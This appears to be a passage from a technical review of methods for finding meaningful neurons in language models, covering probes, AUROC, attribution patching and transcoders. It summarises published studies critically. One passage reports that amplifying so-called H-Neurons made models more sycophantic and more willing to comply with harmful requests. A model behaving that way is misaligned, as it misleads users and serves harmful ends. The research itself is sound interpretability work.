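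MMLU tests knowledge only narrowly. Each question has four options, so random guessing would earn about 25%. An accuracy near zero suggests that the model has stopped giving answers in a valid form, and reveals little about how much it still knows. The stable scores under neuron ablation also come from multiple-choice questions, which are very different from the free-form answers in which refusal occurs. *AXBENCH* (2025), a benchmark for methods of controlling language models, calls for tests on long generated texts and for comparisons with prompting and fine-tuning (further training on examples). Herring and colleagues do not compare their method with prompting or fine-tuning.

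Chawla and Dhiman's experiment illustrates how such measures can miss evasive answers. When they pushed their one neuron towards distance and asked the character what 9 times 6 is, it answered correctly in one of three trials and in others brushed the question off with replies like "Who cares about math". The unmodified model was right all three times. The evasive replies were fluent, so counting repeated n-grams would not have detected the problem.

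## Choosing neurons by how well they predict a property such as sentiment

A neuron with a large contrast score can still be a poor predictor of whether a single prompt has a given property, so some researchers choose neurons by how well they predict that property. They train a classifier, called a probe, on activations from labelled texts and keep the neurons that help it label new texts correctly. The best-known neuron found this way responds to whether a text's sentiment is favourable or unfavourable.

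### The sentiment neuron

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a recurrent network on 82 million Amazon reviews to predict the next byte, which is roughly the next character. A recurrent network reads text one symbol at a time and carries forward a memory of fixed size. Theirs had 4,096 memory cells, which, unlike MLP neurons, carry their values from one character to the next.

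To classify a review, they ran the network over it, took the final values z_1, …, z_4096 of the cells, and fitted a logistic regression:

p(positive) = σ(b + Σ_j w_j z_j)

where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. They also added an L1 penalty, λ Σ_j |w_j|, to the training loss. It grows in proportion to each weight, however small, so training sets the weights of cells that add little to exactly zero. According to OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron*, the classifier used surprisingly few cells, and a closer look led the researchers to a single one that followed sentiment.

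A threshold on this one cell classified 92.30% of the test reviews in a set of IMDB film reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096 cells. Radford and colleagues also fixed the cell at 1 or −1 while the network wrote new reviews. The network wrote praise ("Best hammock ever!") when the cell was at 1 and mostly complaints when it was at −1, though some of the complaints also contained praise. They give no success rate, but the samples they print suggest that the cell can influence what the network writes.

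From the small gap between 92.30% and 92.88%, they inferred that one cell held almost all the information about sentiment that the network had kept. This doesn't follow. The other 4,095 cells could hold the same information a second time, and adding them would then improve the classifier just as little. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, checked this by deleting the cell from the classifier's input and training a new classifier on the rest. The accuracies on four collections of reviews were:

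| Cells available | Stanford Sentiment Treebank | Rotten Tomatoes | Customer reviews | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 91.76% | 87.52% | 91.38% | 92.28% |
| All except the sentiment cell | 91.87% | 86.96% | 90.72% | 91.77% |
| Only the sentiment cell | 88.52% | 84.52% | 88.33% | 91.46% |

Without the sentiment cell, accuracy fell by at most 0.66 percentage points, and on one collection it rose slightly. Donnelly and Roegiest also trained 1,000 classifiers on 100 randomly chosen cells each, and most of them beat the sentiment cell alone. The comparison is uneven because each classifier used 100 cells instead of one, but it confirms that other cells also hold plenty of information about sentiment.

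The sentiment cell is therefore not necessary for predicting sentiment from the network's memory. The network may still need the cell to write a favourable review, because Donnelly and Roegiest removed it only from the classifier's input and left it on in the running network.

In their last experiment, they added the word "Wonderful" to the end of every test sentence from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, and accuracy with all cells fell from 91.76% to 52.17%. Accuracy stayed at about 89% when they used the cells' averages over the whole text instead of their final values. The final values evidently depend heavily on the last few words. Contrasts that use only the activations at the last token of a prompt could have a similar weakness.

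### Sparse probing

With an L1 penalty, the strength λ controls the number of selected neurons only indirectly. Gurnee and colleagues set the number directly with a sparse probe, a linear classifier trained on the neurons of one layer with at most k non-zero weights. For k = 1, it finds the most predictive neuron. For larger k, trying every combination soon becomes impractical, since a layer of 4,096 neurons contains about 8.4 million pairs and 11 billion triples.

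They therefore first keep only the neurons whose mean activation differs most between texts with and without the property. They train a probe on these, drop the neurons with the smallest weights, and repeat, going from k = 256 neurons down to k = 1. For small k they also use an exact algorithm, which provably finds the best set among the neurons that pass the first filter. A neuron that is useful only in combination with others may have a small difference of means, and the filter would then remove it.

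Gurnee and colleagues then plot performance on unseen text against k. They measure it by the F1 score instead of accuracy, because many properties are rare. If 10 of 1,000 texts are French, a probe that never answers "French" is 99% accurate but useless. F1 combines precision P, the share of texts labelled French that are French, with recall R, the share of French texts that the probe finds:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

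The useless probe finds no French text, so its F1 is zero.

A curve that is high at k = 1 means one neuron is enough to predict the property. If the curve starts low and climbs, the layer may represent the property in superposition across several neurons, or the property may be a union of narrower ones. For example, Gurnee and colleagues found separate neurons for different sports, so a probe for "athlete" would need several of them even if each had a clear meaning. In a union like this, only one of the neurons should be active for any given athlete, so researchers can use this to tell a union from superposition.

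A high score at k = 1 can mislead too. One neuron had an F1 above 0.95 for the titles of scientific papers, but titles made up less than half of the tokens that activated it. The rest were section headings, which were so rare among the randomly chosen counterexamples that they hardly affected the score.

Gurnee and colleagues followed some of their probes with an intervention. Probing for the language of a text led them to neurons active almost only on French. They set one such neuron to zero throughout and measured the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token. In the model with 70 million parameters and about 12,000 neurons, the loss on French text rose by 8%, while the loss on other languages was almost unaffected. In the model with 6.9 billion parameters and about 524,000 neurons, French loss rose by only 0.2%. This confirms that the models use the neuron for French,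 but the larger one predicts French text almost as well without it.

### Ranking by the area under the ROC curve

Another method scores neurons one at a time, without training a probe. It labels a review "positive" if the neuron's activation is above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more of the positive reviews but also mislabels more of the negative ones. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the share of positive reviews caught against the share of negative reviews mislabelled, across all thresholds. The area under this curve, AUROC, equals the probability that the neuron is more active on a randomly chosen positive review than on a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counted as half.

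Here are two invented neurons, with activations on four reviews of each kind:

| | Positive reviews | Negative reviews | Difference of means | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron C | 1, 2, 3, 30 | 1.5, 2.5, 3.5, 4.5 | 9 − 3 = 6 | 7/16 ≈ 0.44 |
| Neuron D | 0.5, 0.7, 0.8, 1.0 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.6 | 0.75 − 0.3 = 0.45 | 15/16 ≈ 0.94 |

There are 4 × 4 = 16 ways to pair a positive review with a negative one. Neuron C is more active on the positive review in 7 of them, which is slightly worse than chance. Its large difference of means comes from one extreme value. If this value were 300 instead of 30, the difference would grow to 73.5, but the AUROC would stay the same. Neuron D is more active on the positive review in 15 of the 16 pairs. A neuron with an AUROC near 0 predicts just as well as one near 1, but in the opposite direction, so a ranking should use the AUROC's distance from 0.5.

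If the activations in both groups are normally distributed with the same spread, AUROC depends only on Cohen's d, the difference of means divided by the standard deviation:

AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Neurons A and B from the earlier example, with d = 0.33 and d = 4, would score 0.59 and 0.998. The two rankings come apart when there are outliers, as in neuron C.

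Like Cohen's d, AUROC doesn't depend on the scale of a neuron's activations, which has the same advantage and drawback here. It also misses some of the same neurons as a difference of means. For example, a gated neuron's activation might be 5 on half of the positive reviews, −5 on the other half, and 0 on all negative ones. Its difference of means is 0 and its AUROC is 0.5, although the absolute value of its activation separates the groups perfectly.

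Small samples are a problem here too. With eight texts per group, a neuron unrelated to the property has a 1 in 12,870 chance of being more active on every positive text than on any negative one, which gives an AUROC of 1. About 36 of the 458,752 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B would reach that score by chance, and about 36 more would have an AUROC of 0, so a ranking from so few texts should be checked on new texts.

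### How a good probe can hide a poor ranking

Researchers often judge a ranking of neurons by training a probe on the top k and measuring the probe's accuracy. In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov (2021) argue that this confuses the quality of the ranking with the quality of the probe, because a powerful probe can do well even with badly chosen neurons.

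They tested this on multilingual BERT, an older transformer that predicts words from the text on both sides. Here, a "neuron" is one of the 768 entries of a word's vector after a layer, which is closer to an entry of the residual stream than to an MLP neuron. They combined two kinds of probe with seven rankings of the neurons: one from each of three methods, the same three reversed, and a random one. They used each combination to predict grammatical attributes such as tense or gender, in 156 settings that varied the language, the attribute and the layer. In about half of the settings, one probe with a random or even a reversed ranking beat the other probe with its best ranking, once the sets of neurons were large enough.

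Part of the explanation was memorisation. One of the probes was better at learning labels assigned to words at random, so some of its accuracy on real attributes probably came from remembering individual words. When the same probe was used throughout, neurons from the top of a ranking generally predicted better than random ones, and random ones better than those from the bottom, as expected. The objection therefore mainly affects comparisons between methods that each use their own probe.

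Antverg and Belinkov also point out that a model may not use the information that a probe finds. To test whether it does, they shifted the top-ranked neurons from their average for one value of an attribute towards their average for another, for example from present to past tense. They then counted how often only that attribute changed in the model's output, as when "makes" became "made". Ranking by difference of means usually did best on this test, although it had usually trailed in the probing tests. For grammatical number in Spanish at layer 12, it changed 40% of outputs as intended with 80 neurons, while the ranking from a linear probe changed 23% with 150.

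This test may favour the difference of means, because the intervention moves each neuron in proportion to that difference. The ranking therefore selects the neurons that the intervention will move furthest. When Antverg and Belinkov set neurons to zero instead, no ranking was clearly better than the others, and in most settings they could zero at least 200 of the 768 without changing the output. The first test is good evidence that the neurons that predict a property differ from the ones the model uses, but weaker evidence that a difference of means is the best way to find the ones it uses.

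### Sentiment in transformers

In transformers, researchers have mostly found sentiment along a direction in the residual stream. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, looked for such a direction in GPT-2 and Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. They filled templates such as "I thought this movie was …" with favourable or unfavourable words and computed a direction in five ways, including a difference of means and a logistic regression. In the first layer of GPT-2 Small, the five directions had cosine similarities between 0.73 and 0.99. None had its weight on just a few coordinates, which is expected because the residual stream has no privileged axes.

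To test whether the model uses the direction, they took film reviews that Pythia-2.8B classified correctly and removed the direction from the residual stream at every token and layer. Accuracy fell from 100% to 62%. Removing random directions changed it by less than one point. Removing the direction only at commas lowered accuracy by 18 points, so the model seems to collect the sentiment of a phrase at the punctuation that follows it. Searching for sentiment neurons using only the activations at words like "terrible" could miss this step.

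The direction that best predicts sentiment does not necessarily have the largest effect on the model's output. In GPT-2 Small, logistic regression was the most accurate at telling positive from negative words, at 89%. A direction that Tigges and colleagues had trained specifically to change the model's output came second, at 86%. But when they patched a single direction between positive and negative reviews in Pythia-1.4B, the direction trained to change the output reversed 53.5% of the answers, while the one from logistic regression reversed only 16.8%.

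Tigges and colleagues also looked briefly at neurons, comparing the output vector d_j of each neuron in GPT-2 Small with the sentiment direction. A few had unusually high similarity. One is active on "hesitate" after a negation, as in "I would not hesitate", and another on "but" after "not bad". These neurons seem to correct the sentiment of particular phrases, so their role is much narrower than the sentiment cell's. The researchers call the examples anecdotal and report no ablation of these neurons.

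Architecture may explain the difference from the recurrent network. Radford and colleagues suggested that their network's gates, which act on each memory cell separately, may lead it to represent a concept in a single cell. A transformer's residual stream has no such gates.

Later work supports the causal role of a sentiment direction but makes it less clear what that direction represents. *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) removed an axis between unpleasant and pleasant emotions in three Llama and Qwen models. This lowered sentiment classification accuracy by 5 to 37 points, while removing random directions lowered it by at most 0.88 points. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) finds that emotion directions overlap substantially with sentiment directions, so an effect on sentiment may not come from anything specific to emotion. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large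 Language Models* (2026) argues that one shared direction may not fully capture sentiment, and compares positive and negative versions of the same event across different uses of language.

*Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025) studies individual MLP neurons, but for specific emotions such as anger rather than for sentiment in general. It sets the top-ranked neurons in every layer to zero at the last token and measures how strongly the residual stream still points in the emotion's direction, summed over layers. This score drops sharply when two to four neurons per layer are zeroed, then barely changes as the number rises to 128. A few neurons per layer therefore seem to account for most of the drop that MLP ablation can produce. But the score measures only internal activations, so a lower score does not establish that the model's text becomes less emotional.

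### Neurons that predict hallucination

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, used a sparse probe to look for neurons that predict hallucinations, meaning plausible but false answers. They asked models trivia questions ten times each and kept 1,000 questions that a model always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered wrongly. Another model marked the words that contained the actual answer. For every neuron, they computed its share of the MLP's output,

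‖h_j d_j‖ / ‖m‖

and averaged it over the answer words and, separately, over the other words. The share is a ratio of lengths, so it ignores whether the neuron adds or subtracts its vector.

They then trained a logistic regression with an L1 penalty to recognise the answer words in false answers. They used correct answers and all other words as counterexamples, to exclude neurons that are active in answers or sentences generally. The neurons with positive weights are the "H-Neurons". Llama-3.1-8B has about nine of them, or 0.02 per thousand neurons.

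On new trivia questions, probes restricted to these neurons recognised false answers with 70% to 84% accuracy in six models of 4 to 70 billion parameters. Probes on the same number of random neurons reached 56% to 68%. The selected neurons did better in 23 of 24 comparisons, although Gao and colleagues write that this held for every model and test set. The exception in their results is Llama-3.1-8B on questions about invented things, where the probe on selected neurons was right 43.1% of the time, against 50.6% with random neurons.

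Gao and colleagues multiplied the neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3. With larger factors, the models were generally more willing to accept false premises, follow misleading texts and comply with harmful requests. They also became more sycophantic, giving up correct answers more often when the user objected, although in Gemma-3-4B sycophancy rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons encode a general tendency to comply.

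So the intervention confirms that the neurons influence behaviour, but mostly for behaviours other than the false trivia answers that the probe had learned to predict. The main results for scaling don't include random neurons, which were the baseline for prediction, so some of the effect may come from disturbing the model. Gao and colleagues also didn't select the neurons by prediction alone, because they chose the strength of the penalty partly by how well a model still answered trivia questions with the neurons suppressed.

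Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the search in Gemma 3 4B and its medical variant MedGemma 4B, using a simpler labelling of whole answers. A few neurons were again predictive. In Gemma, nine neurons gave an AUROC of 0.811 on trivia questions and eight gave 0.974 on biomedical ones, but four reached only 0.628 on questions from web searches. Cavus and colleagues report larger gaps than the original ones on the first two sets, but the comparison is unsound because their gaps are AUROC minus 0.5, while the original gaps are differences in accuracy between selected and random neurons.

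Their intervention is less convincing. These are the shares of correct answers:

| | Unmodified | Selected neurons at zero | Selected neurons doubled | Random neurons from the same layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, trivia | 49.6% | 47.2% | 49.0% | 48.2% |
| MedGemma, biomedical | 48.6% | 47.7% | 46.7% | 50.4% |

Cavus and colleagues report a statistically significant effect beyond that of random neurons, but their test compares the zeroed model only with the unmodified one. In Gemma, zeroing random neurons accounts for 1.4 of the 2.4 points lost. In MedGemma, zeroing random neurons raised accuracy by 1.8 points, a change twice as large as that from zeroing the selected neurons. If the selected neurons caused false answers, one might also expect accuracy to rise without them, but it fell. The model may have become more cautious and refused more often, which the scoring counts as wrong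 answers, but one cannot tell from the figures whether that happened.

The selection was also unstable. When two neurons have nearly the same activations, an L1 penalty tends to keep one and drop the other more or less arbitrarily. Of the 22 neurons selected in Gemma across the three question sets, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 in absolute value with a neuron that the probe had left out. Cavus and colleagues repeated the selection on random resamples of the training data and measured the overlap between two sets as the number of neurons in both divided by the number in at least one. The average overlap was between 0.45 and 0.69, depending on the questions. No neuron was selected for all three kinds of question, but every probe predicted false answers better than chance on the two kinds it wasn't trained on. The probe trained on trivia reached an AUROC of 0.868 on the biomedical questions,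 although it shared only four neurons with the biomedical probe.

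## Estimating each neuron's effect on the output from gradients

Contrast scores and probes describe how a neuron's activation varies between texts, but not how that activation affects the rest of the model. Gradients can give every neuron an attribution score with little compute. This score estimates how much the neuron's activation changes a chosen output, such as the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is".

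### Large differences with little effect

Suppose a neuron in the last layer is much more active on "The parents" than on "The parent". If w_are and w_is are the rows for the two verbs in the matrix that produces the logits, and we ignore the rescaling step before it, the neuron contributes

h_j d_j · (w_are − w_is)

to the logit difference. When d_j is perpendicular to w_are − w_is, this is zero, however active the neuron is. Such a neuron might respond to the final "s" and raise the logit of "and", or raise "are" and "is" equally. In earlier layers there is another possibility, which is that later attention and MLPs make no use of what the neuron adds.

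One could find out by patching each neuron in turn, but in Llama-3.1-8B that takes 458,752 runs for every pair of prompts and every token position. Attribution patching replaces these runs with a linear approximation. For a prompt x, a counterfactual prompt x′ and an output m, the score is

A_j = (h_j(x) − h_j(x′)) · ∂m/∂h_j

averaged over many pairs. The derivative, taken at x, is the change in m per unit of change in the neuron's activation, including everything that happens in later layers. A single backward pass through the model computes it for all neurons at once. The whole procedure therefore needs two ordinary runs and one backward pass, as Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, point out.

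Including the gradient can reverse a ranking, as with these two invented neurons:

| | "The parents" | "The parent" | Difference | Gradient | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron E | 6 | 1 | 5 | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| Neuron F | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Neuron E ranks first by contrast score, but replacing its activation with the one from "The parent" should lower the logit difference by only about 0.1, compared with 0.4 for neuron F.

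Multiplying by the gradient also solves the scale problem with raw differences. Shifting a neuron's strength between its input and output weights changes the difference and the gradient by reciprocal factors, which cancel in the product. Scores from different layers therefore share a unit, the change in the output.

Shilov and colleagues checked a simple version of this score against neurons that Feucht and colleagues had already linked to arithmetic in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B. They multiplied each activation by the gradient of the log-probability of the model's most likely next token. The 40 highest-scoring neurons in the layer included 17 of the 28 known neurons for addition and 14 of the 15 for questions about weekdays. Forty neurons chosen at random from the layer's 14,336 would include fewer than one from either set on average. Feucht and colleagues had chosen their neurons by how well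 the output weights matched directions important for arithmetic, so two different selection methods largely agree.

### Integrated gradients

A gradient gives the slope at a neuron's original activation, but the slope may change between that activation and the patched one. Suppose the logit difference rises by 2 as a neuron's activation goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. If the activation is 4 on "The parents" and 0 on "The parent", patching the neuron from 4 to 0 lowers the logit difference by 2. But the slope at 4 is zero, so the attribution score is zero.

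Integrated gradients, a method that researchers first used to attribute a network's output to its inputs, averages the slope over the whole path between the two activations:

A_j = (h_j(x) − h_j(x′)) ∫₀¹ ∂m/∂h_j(α) dα

where h_j(α) = h_j(x′) + α (h_j(x) − h_j(x′)). In the example, the slope is 2 for the first quarter of the path and 0 for the rest. The average is 0.5, which gives the correct score of 4 × 0.5 = 2.

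In practice, one computes the slope at a limited number of points. With ten equal steps, the points are 0.4, 0.8, 1.2 and so on up to 4. Only the first two have a slope of 2, so the average slope is 0.4 and the score is 1.6. More steps would reduce the error, but each one needs another backward pass.

When integrated gradients are applied to a model's inputs, the scores are guaranteed to add up to the total change in the output. Arora and colleagues note that the method can be applied to activations inside a network in several ways, and that the guarantee may not hold for these. They use a version that moves the activations themselves from their counterfactual to their original values in ten steps.

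### Relevance patching

Relevance patching, or RelP, needs only one backward pass. It keeps the formula for attribution patching but takes the gradient in a simplified copy of the model, in which parts of the nonlinear operations are frozen at the values they had on the prompt:

| Operation | Definition | Frozen part |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling of the residual stream | x_i / √(ε + mean of x²) | The square root |
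| Swish | z σ(z) | σ(z) |
| Attention | Σ_k A_qk v_k | The attention weights A_qk |

Here ε is a small constant, A_qk is the weight that position q gives to position k, and v_k is the information taken from position k. With these parts frozen, each operation only multiplies its input by constants. The copy still gives the same output on the original prompt, so only the backward pass changes. However, the estimate leaves out any effect a neuron has through the frozen parts, for example by changing a later layer's attention weights.

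The gated MLP needs one more rule, because it multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. With s for the frozen value of σ(g_j · x), the activation is

h_j = s (g_j · x) (u_j · x)

Take the earlier example with gate product 3 and other product −2. Then s is about 0.953 and h_j about −5.72. To attribute this activation, one multiplies each factor by the gradient with respect to it:

gate: 3 × (0.953 × −2) ≈ −5.72

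other factor: −2 × (0.953 × 3) ≈ −5.72

The two add up to −11.4, twice the actual activation. Each pass through a gated MLP would double the score, so a path through ten of them would make it 1,024 times too large. The half rule divides the gradient by two at every such product. Arora and colleagues prove that the scores of a function's inputs then add up to its output, a property that integrated gradients need many backward passes to approximate.

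Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared the scores with the results of actual patching in eight models. They used prompts like "Then, John and Mary went to the park. John gave a ring to", where the model should continue with "Mary", and counterfactual prompts with the two names swapped. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with actual patching was 0.006 for ordinary attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. They summed the scores over all entries of an output before comparing, so these correlations apply to whole MLPs and not to single neurons.

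RelP's advantage is less clear on a public benchmark of circuit-finding methods, where the units are again whole MLPs and attention heads. Arora and colleagues describe RelP as the best method there, but in their results RelP and a form of ordinary attribution patching both have an average error of 0.08. Two versions of integrated gradients do worse, at 0.10 and 0.16. The main evidence for using RelP on neurons therefore comes from the agreement experiments below, which compare it with integrated gradients.

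### Faithfulness and completeness

Attribution scores are estimates, so researchers still have to test the selected neurons in the original model. Arora and colleagues do this with two measures from earlier work on circuits. They ablate neurons by setting them to their average activation over a dataset, and measure the mean logit difference m in four conditions: the unmodified model, m(M); only the set C left intact, m(C); only the set C ablated, m(C̄); and everything ablated, m(∅). Then

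faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

completeness = (m(C̄) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Suppose the unmodified model's logit for the correct verb is 4.5 higher than for the incorrect one. This difference falls to 0.5 when all MLP neurons are ablated, to 4.1 when all except the selected ones are ablated, and to 1.3 when only the selected ones are ablated. Faithfulness is then (4.1 − 0.5)/(4.5 − 0.5) = 0.9, and completeness is (1.3 − 0.5)/(4.5 − 0.5) = 0.2. The ideal values are 1 and 0 respectively. Despite the name, lower completeness is better, because it means the model's preference for the correct verb depends little on neurons that weren't selected.

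Faithfulness tests whether a set of neurons is sufficient, and completeness tests whether it is necessary. A set can pass one test and fail the other. For example, when two groups of neurons are redundant, a set containing only one of them passes the faithfulness test with a score of 1 but fails the completeness test, where its score is also 1.

"Everything" here means all units of the kind under study. When these are MLP neurons, attention keeps running in all four conditions, so a faithfulness of 0.9 means that the set, together with attention, preserves 90% of what the MLP neurons contribute to the preference. Both measures use averages over prompts, so a preference that is too strong after some openings can offset one that is too weak after others.

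### Verb agreement with about 200 neurons

Arora and colleagues used four kinds of sentence opening, each paired with a version in which the subject's number changes:

| Construction | Opening | Verb | Counterfactual | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | are | The parent | is |
| Within a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | like | The athlete that the manager | likes |
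| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | does | The athletes that the managers like | do |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | have | The secretary near the cars | has |

For each construction, they computed attribution scores on 300 pairs in the base Llama 3.1 8B model. They then selected sets of the highest-scoring units, in many sizes, and measured each set's faithfulness and completeness on 40 new pairs.

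Their first comparison used integrated gradients throughout and varied only the kind of unit. It showed the hundredfold advantage mentioned earlier of hidden-layer entries over entries of the MLP's output, at similar faithfulness and completeness. The ratio was again about 100 in Gemma 2 2B, and the 9-billion-parameter version showed the same pattern. Earlier studies had used the MLP's output as their neuron baseline, which probably made neurons look worse than they are. Hidden-layer neurons also have more extreme scores, so a few of them can account for a larger part of the total effect.

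With integrated gradients, Arora and colleagues still needed somewhat fewer sparse autoencoder features than neurons. The gap closed when they switched to RelP. About 200 neurons then reached near-perfect faithfulness and completeness, averaged over the four constructions, and RelP needed one backward pass instead of ten. The sparse autoencoders came from a public collection for the same model and had eight times as many features as there are entries in the vectors they encode. In Gemma 2 2B, autoencoders with about four times as many features made little difference.

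The circuits could include an autoencoder's reconstruction error as an additional unit, which avoided one obvious bias against the autoencoders in the comparison. This unit carries whatever the features missed, and nobody knows what it represents. Neurons have no reconstruction error, because together they are exactly what the MLP computes.

Arora and colleagues count a neuron once for each token position where it appears, so their figure of 200 may include fewer than 200 distinct neurons. For "The secretaries near the cars", neuron 12056 of layer 19 counts three times because it appears at "secretaries", "near" and "cars". They keep or ablate each neuron only at particular positions, which is a narrower intervention than switching it off everywhere, as Herring and colleagues do for refusal. The circuit works on new nouns and verbs, but the 40 test pairs follow the same templates as the 300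 training pairs, so it may not work as well in ordinary prose.

In the circuit for "The secretaries near the cars", the highest-scoring neurons at "secretaries" and "near" lie in layers 12 to 25, and several respond to grammatical number. One in layer 17 is active on plural nouns in several languages. At "cars", where the model predicts the verb, the three highest-scoring neurons are in layers 29 and 30. One is active before forms of the verb "be" in languages including English, Dutch and Italian.

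This supports the suggestion that Herring and colleagues found agreement neurons mostly in the last layers because they read activations only at the last token. The neurons that register the subject's number seem to act earlier, at the subject. The two studies also used different models and scores, so the choice of token probably doesn't fully explain the difference in their results.

### Dropping the paired prompts

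For most behaviours nobody has pairs of prompts that differ in a single word. Arora and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with only the original openings, using zero in place of the counterfactual activation:

A_j = h_j(x) · ∂m/∂h_j

The score now estimates the effect of removing the neuron's whole activation, including parts unrelated to grammatical number. Circuits of hidden-layer neurons were still much smaller than circuits of the other kinds of unit, and RelP still needed fewer neurons than integrated gradients. Both results also held when the evaluation replaced ablated activations with zero instead of the average. This version doesn't need a second prompt, but it still needs a second answer because the output is the difference between the correct and the incorrect verb.

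They also traced connections by applying the same kind of score to the effect of one neuron on another. Among the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, it took about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness above 80%. So even for a simple point of grammar, a short list of neurons can have far too many connections for a person to read through.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

A model might answer "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" by first working out the state and then its capital. Earlier work with learned features had found signs of these intermediate steps in another model, and Arora and colleagues looked for them in the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They wrote 50 such questions. They used the sum of the five highest logits as the output and kept every neuron whose score was at least 0.5% of that sum.

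For the Dallas question, this gave 257 neurons, each with a description that a language model had written from the texts that activate it. The researchers picked 23 neurons with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, which they named "Dallas", "Texas", "state", "capital", "say a capital" and "say Austin". They then multiplied the activations in each group by a constant between −4 and 4. This changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of a different state, which fits the idea that these neurons carry the intermediate step.

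This is weaker evidence than the agreement results. The researchers chose the neurons by hand based on their descriptions and picked one multiplier for each group, which gave them some freedom to find combinations that work. The sum of five logits also doesn't isolate the correct answer, so a neuron that raises all five equally gets a high score without helping the model choose between them.

They also tested a single neuron on a larger set of 50 questions. This neuron, number 8079 in layer 23, had the highest score in the "say a capital" group. Multiplying its activation by a factor between 0 and 2 could change the top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas", in most of the questions. The model seems to use this neuron to get from a state to its capital, although other neurons may be just as important for that step.

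### Neurons or learned features

The obvious objection to explaining a behaviour with a few neurons is superposition. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda argue in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that interpretable features are typically combinations of extremely many neurons, so tracing a behaviour through MLPs tends to produce circuits too large to analyse. They propose transcoders as a solution.

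The agreement result answers the part of this objection about size, at least for agreement. It doesn't show that the neurons have clear meanings, because a small set of neurons can carry a behaviour even if each neuron also does other things. The highest-scoring neuron at "secretaries" activates negatively on plural subjects in English. Its positive activations are less clean and seem to fall mostly on forms of "to be able to" in Spanish and Portuguese. Grammatical number is also a favourable case, because it matters in almost every sentence and superposition may mainly affect rare features.

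Shabalin and Piotrowski tested neurons more broadly, by replacing an MLP with only its most active neurons at each token. They treated positive and negative activations of the same neuron as two separate units. This alone did worse than transcoders, so they trained one linear map to correct the output of the neurons they kept. With this correction, the model's predictions stayed closer to the original than with transcoders, even though the transcoders reproduced the MLP's output vector more accurately. Part of what transcoders reproduce therefore seems to have little influence on predictions. The correction needs training, however, which makes the method less simple than using plain neurons.

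They also examined how many transcoder features are properties of the model and how many are products of training. They trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights, and counted the features that appeared in both:

| Features in each transcoder | Found in both | Of these, close to a single neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,100 |
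| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 |

At a width of one million, about 98% of the features did not reappear. Of those that did, roughly half to three quarters closely matched a neuron. The features that match neurons also accounted for nearly all of the similarity between the transcoder and the MLP in how small input changes affect the output. When Shabalin and Piotrowski removed the contributions of the transcoder features that match the known arithmetic neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, addition accuracy fell from 94.3% to 30.6%.

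These findings support Arora and colleagues' advice to try neurons first, but they don't rule out superposition. In an example from Shabalin and Piotrowski, three neurons in layer 22 are active when Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", and each also responds to unrelated things. Each transcoder feature in that layer combines two to four neurons, and some of these features respond only to "red". In tracing experiments with 10 to 100 active units per token, one family of transcoders also explained more of the model's predictions than neurons did, but another family did not. These results all come from base models, and the 13 public transcoders are for models that use every neuron for every token.

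Many recent models are mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small MLPs, the experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. Shilov and colleagues report that *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found evidence of sparse neuron computation in one such model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and gave short descriptions of neurons that can predict when they are strongly active. The two papers share an author, Owen Lewis, so this support is not independent. The descriptions also concern strong activations, which descriptions of neurons in ordinary models predict well too.

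*The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) also reports that neurons in mixture-of-experts models respond to significantly fewer unrelated things than neurons in ordinary models, perhaps because each expert receives only some kinds of token. However, it recommends interpreting whole experts rather than individual neurons. When Shabalin and Piotrowski repeated their test with two-word phrases on Gemma 4 26B-A4B, another mixture-of-experts model, neurons passed it for 20.1% of the phrases, compared with almost none in ordinary models, but most phrases still had no matching neuron.

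### Choosing an output to differentiate

Researchers only have to sort prompts into two groups to use a contrast, but to get an attribution score they also have to express the behaviour as a differentiable number that the model computes. This is easy for subject-verb agreement, where the behaviour is choosing "are" over "is". The paired version also needs prompts whose tokens line up, so that each activation has a counterpart.

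The output used to compute the gradients can be chosen automatically. Shilov and colleagues use the log-probability of the model's most likely next token, which allowed them to score neurons on ten million prompts without naming any behaviour in advance. But the score then estimates a neuron's effect on that token, whatever it happens to be. They also score neurons only at the last position, and acknowledge that they will miss neurons that affect the output from earlier positions in the prompt.

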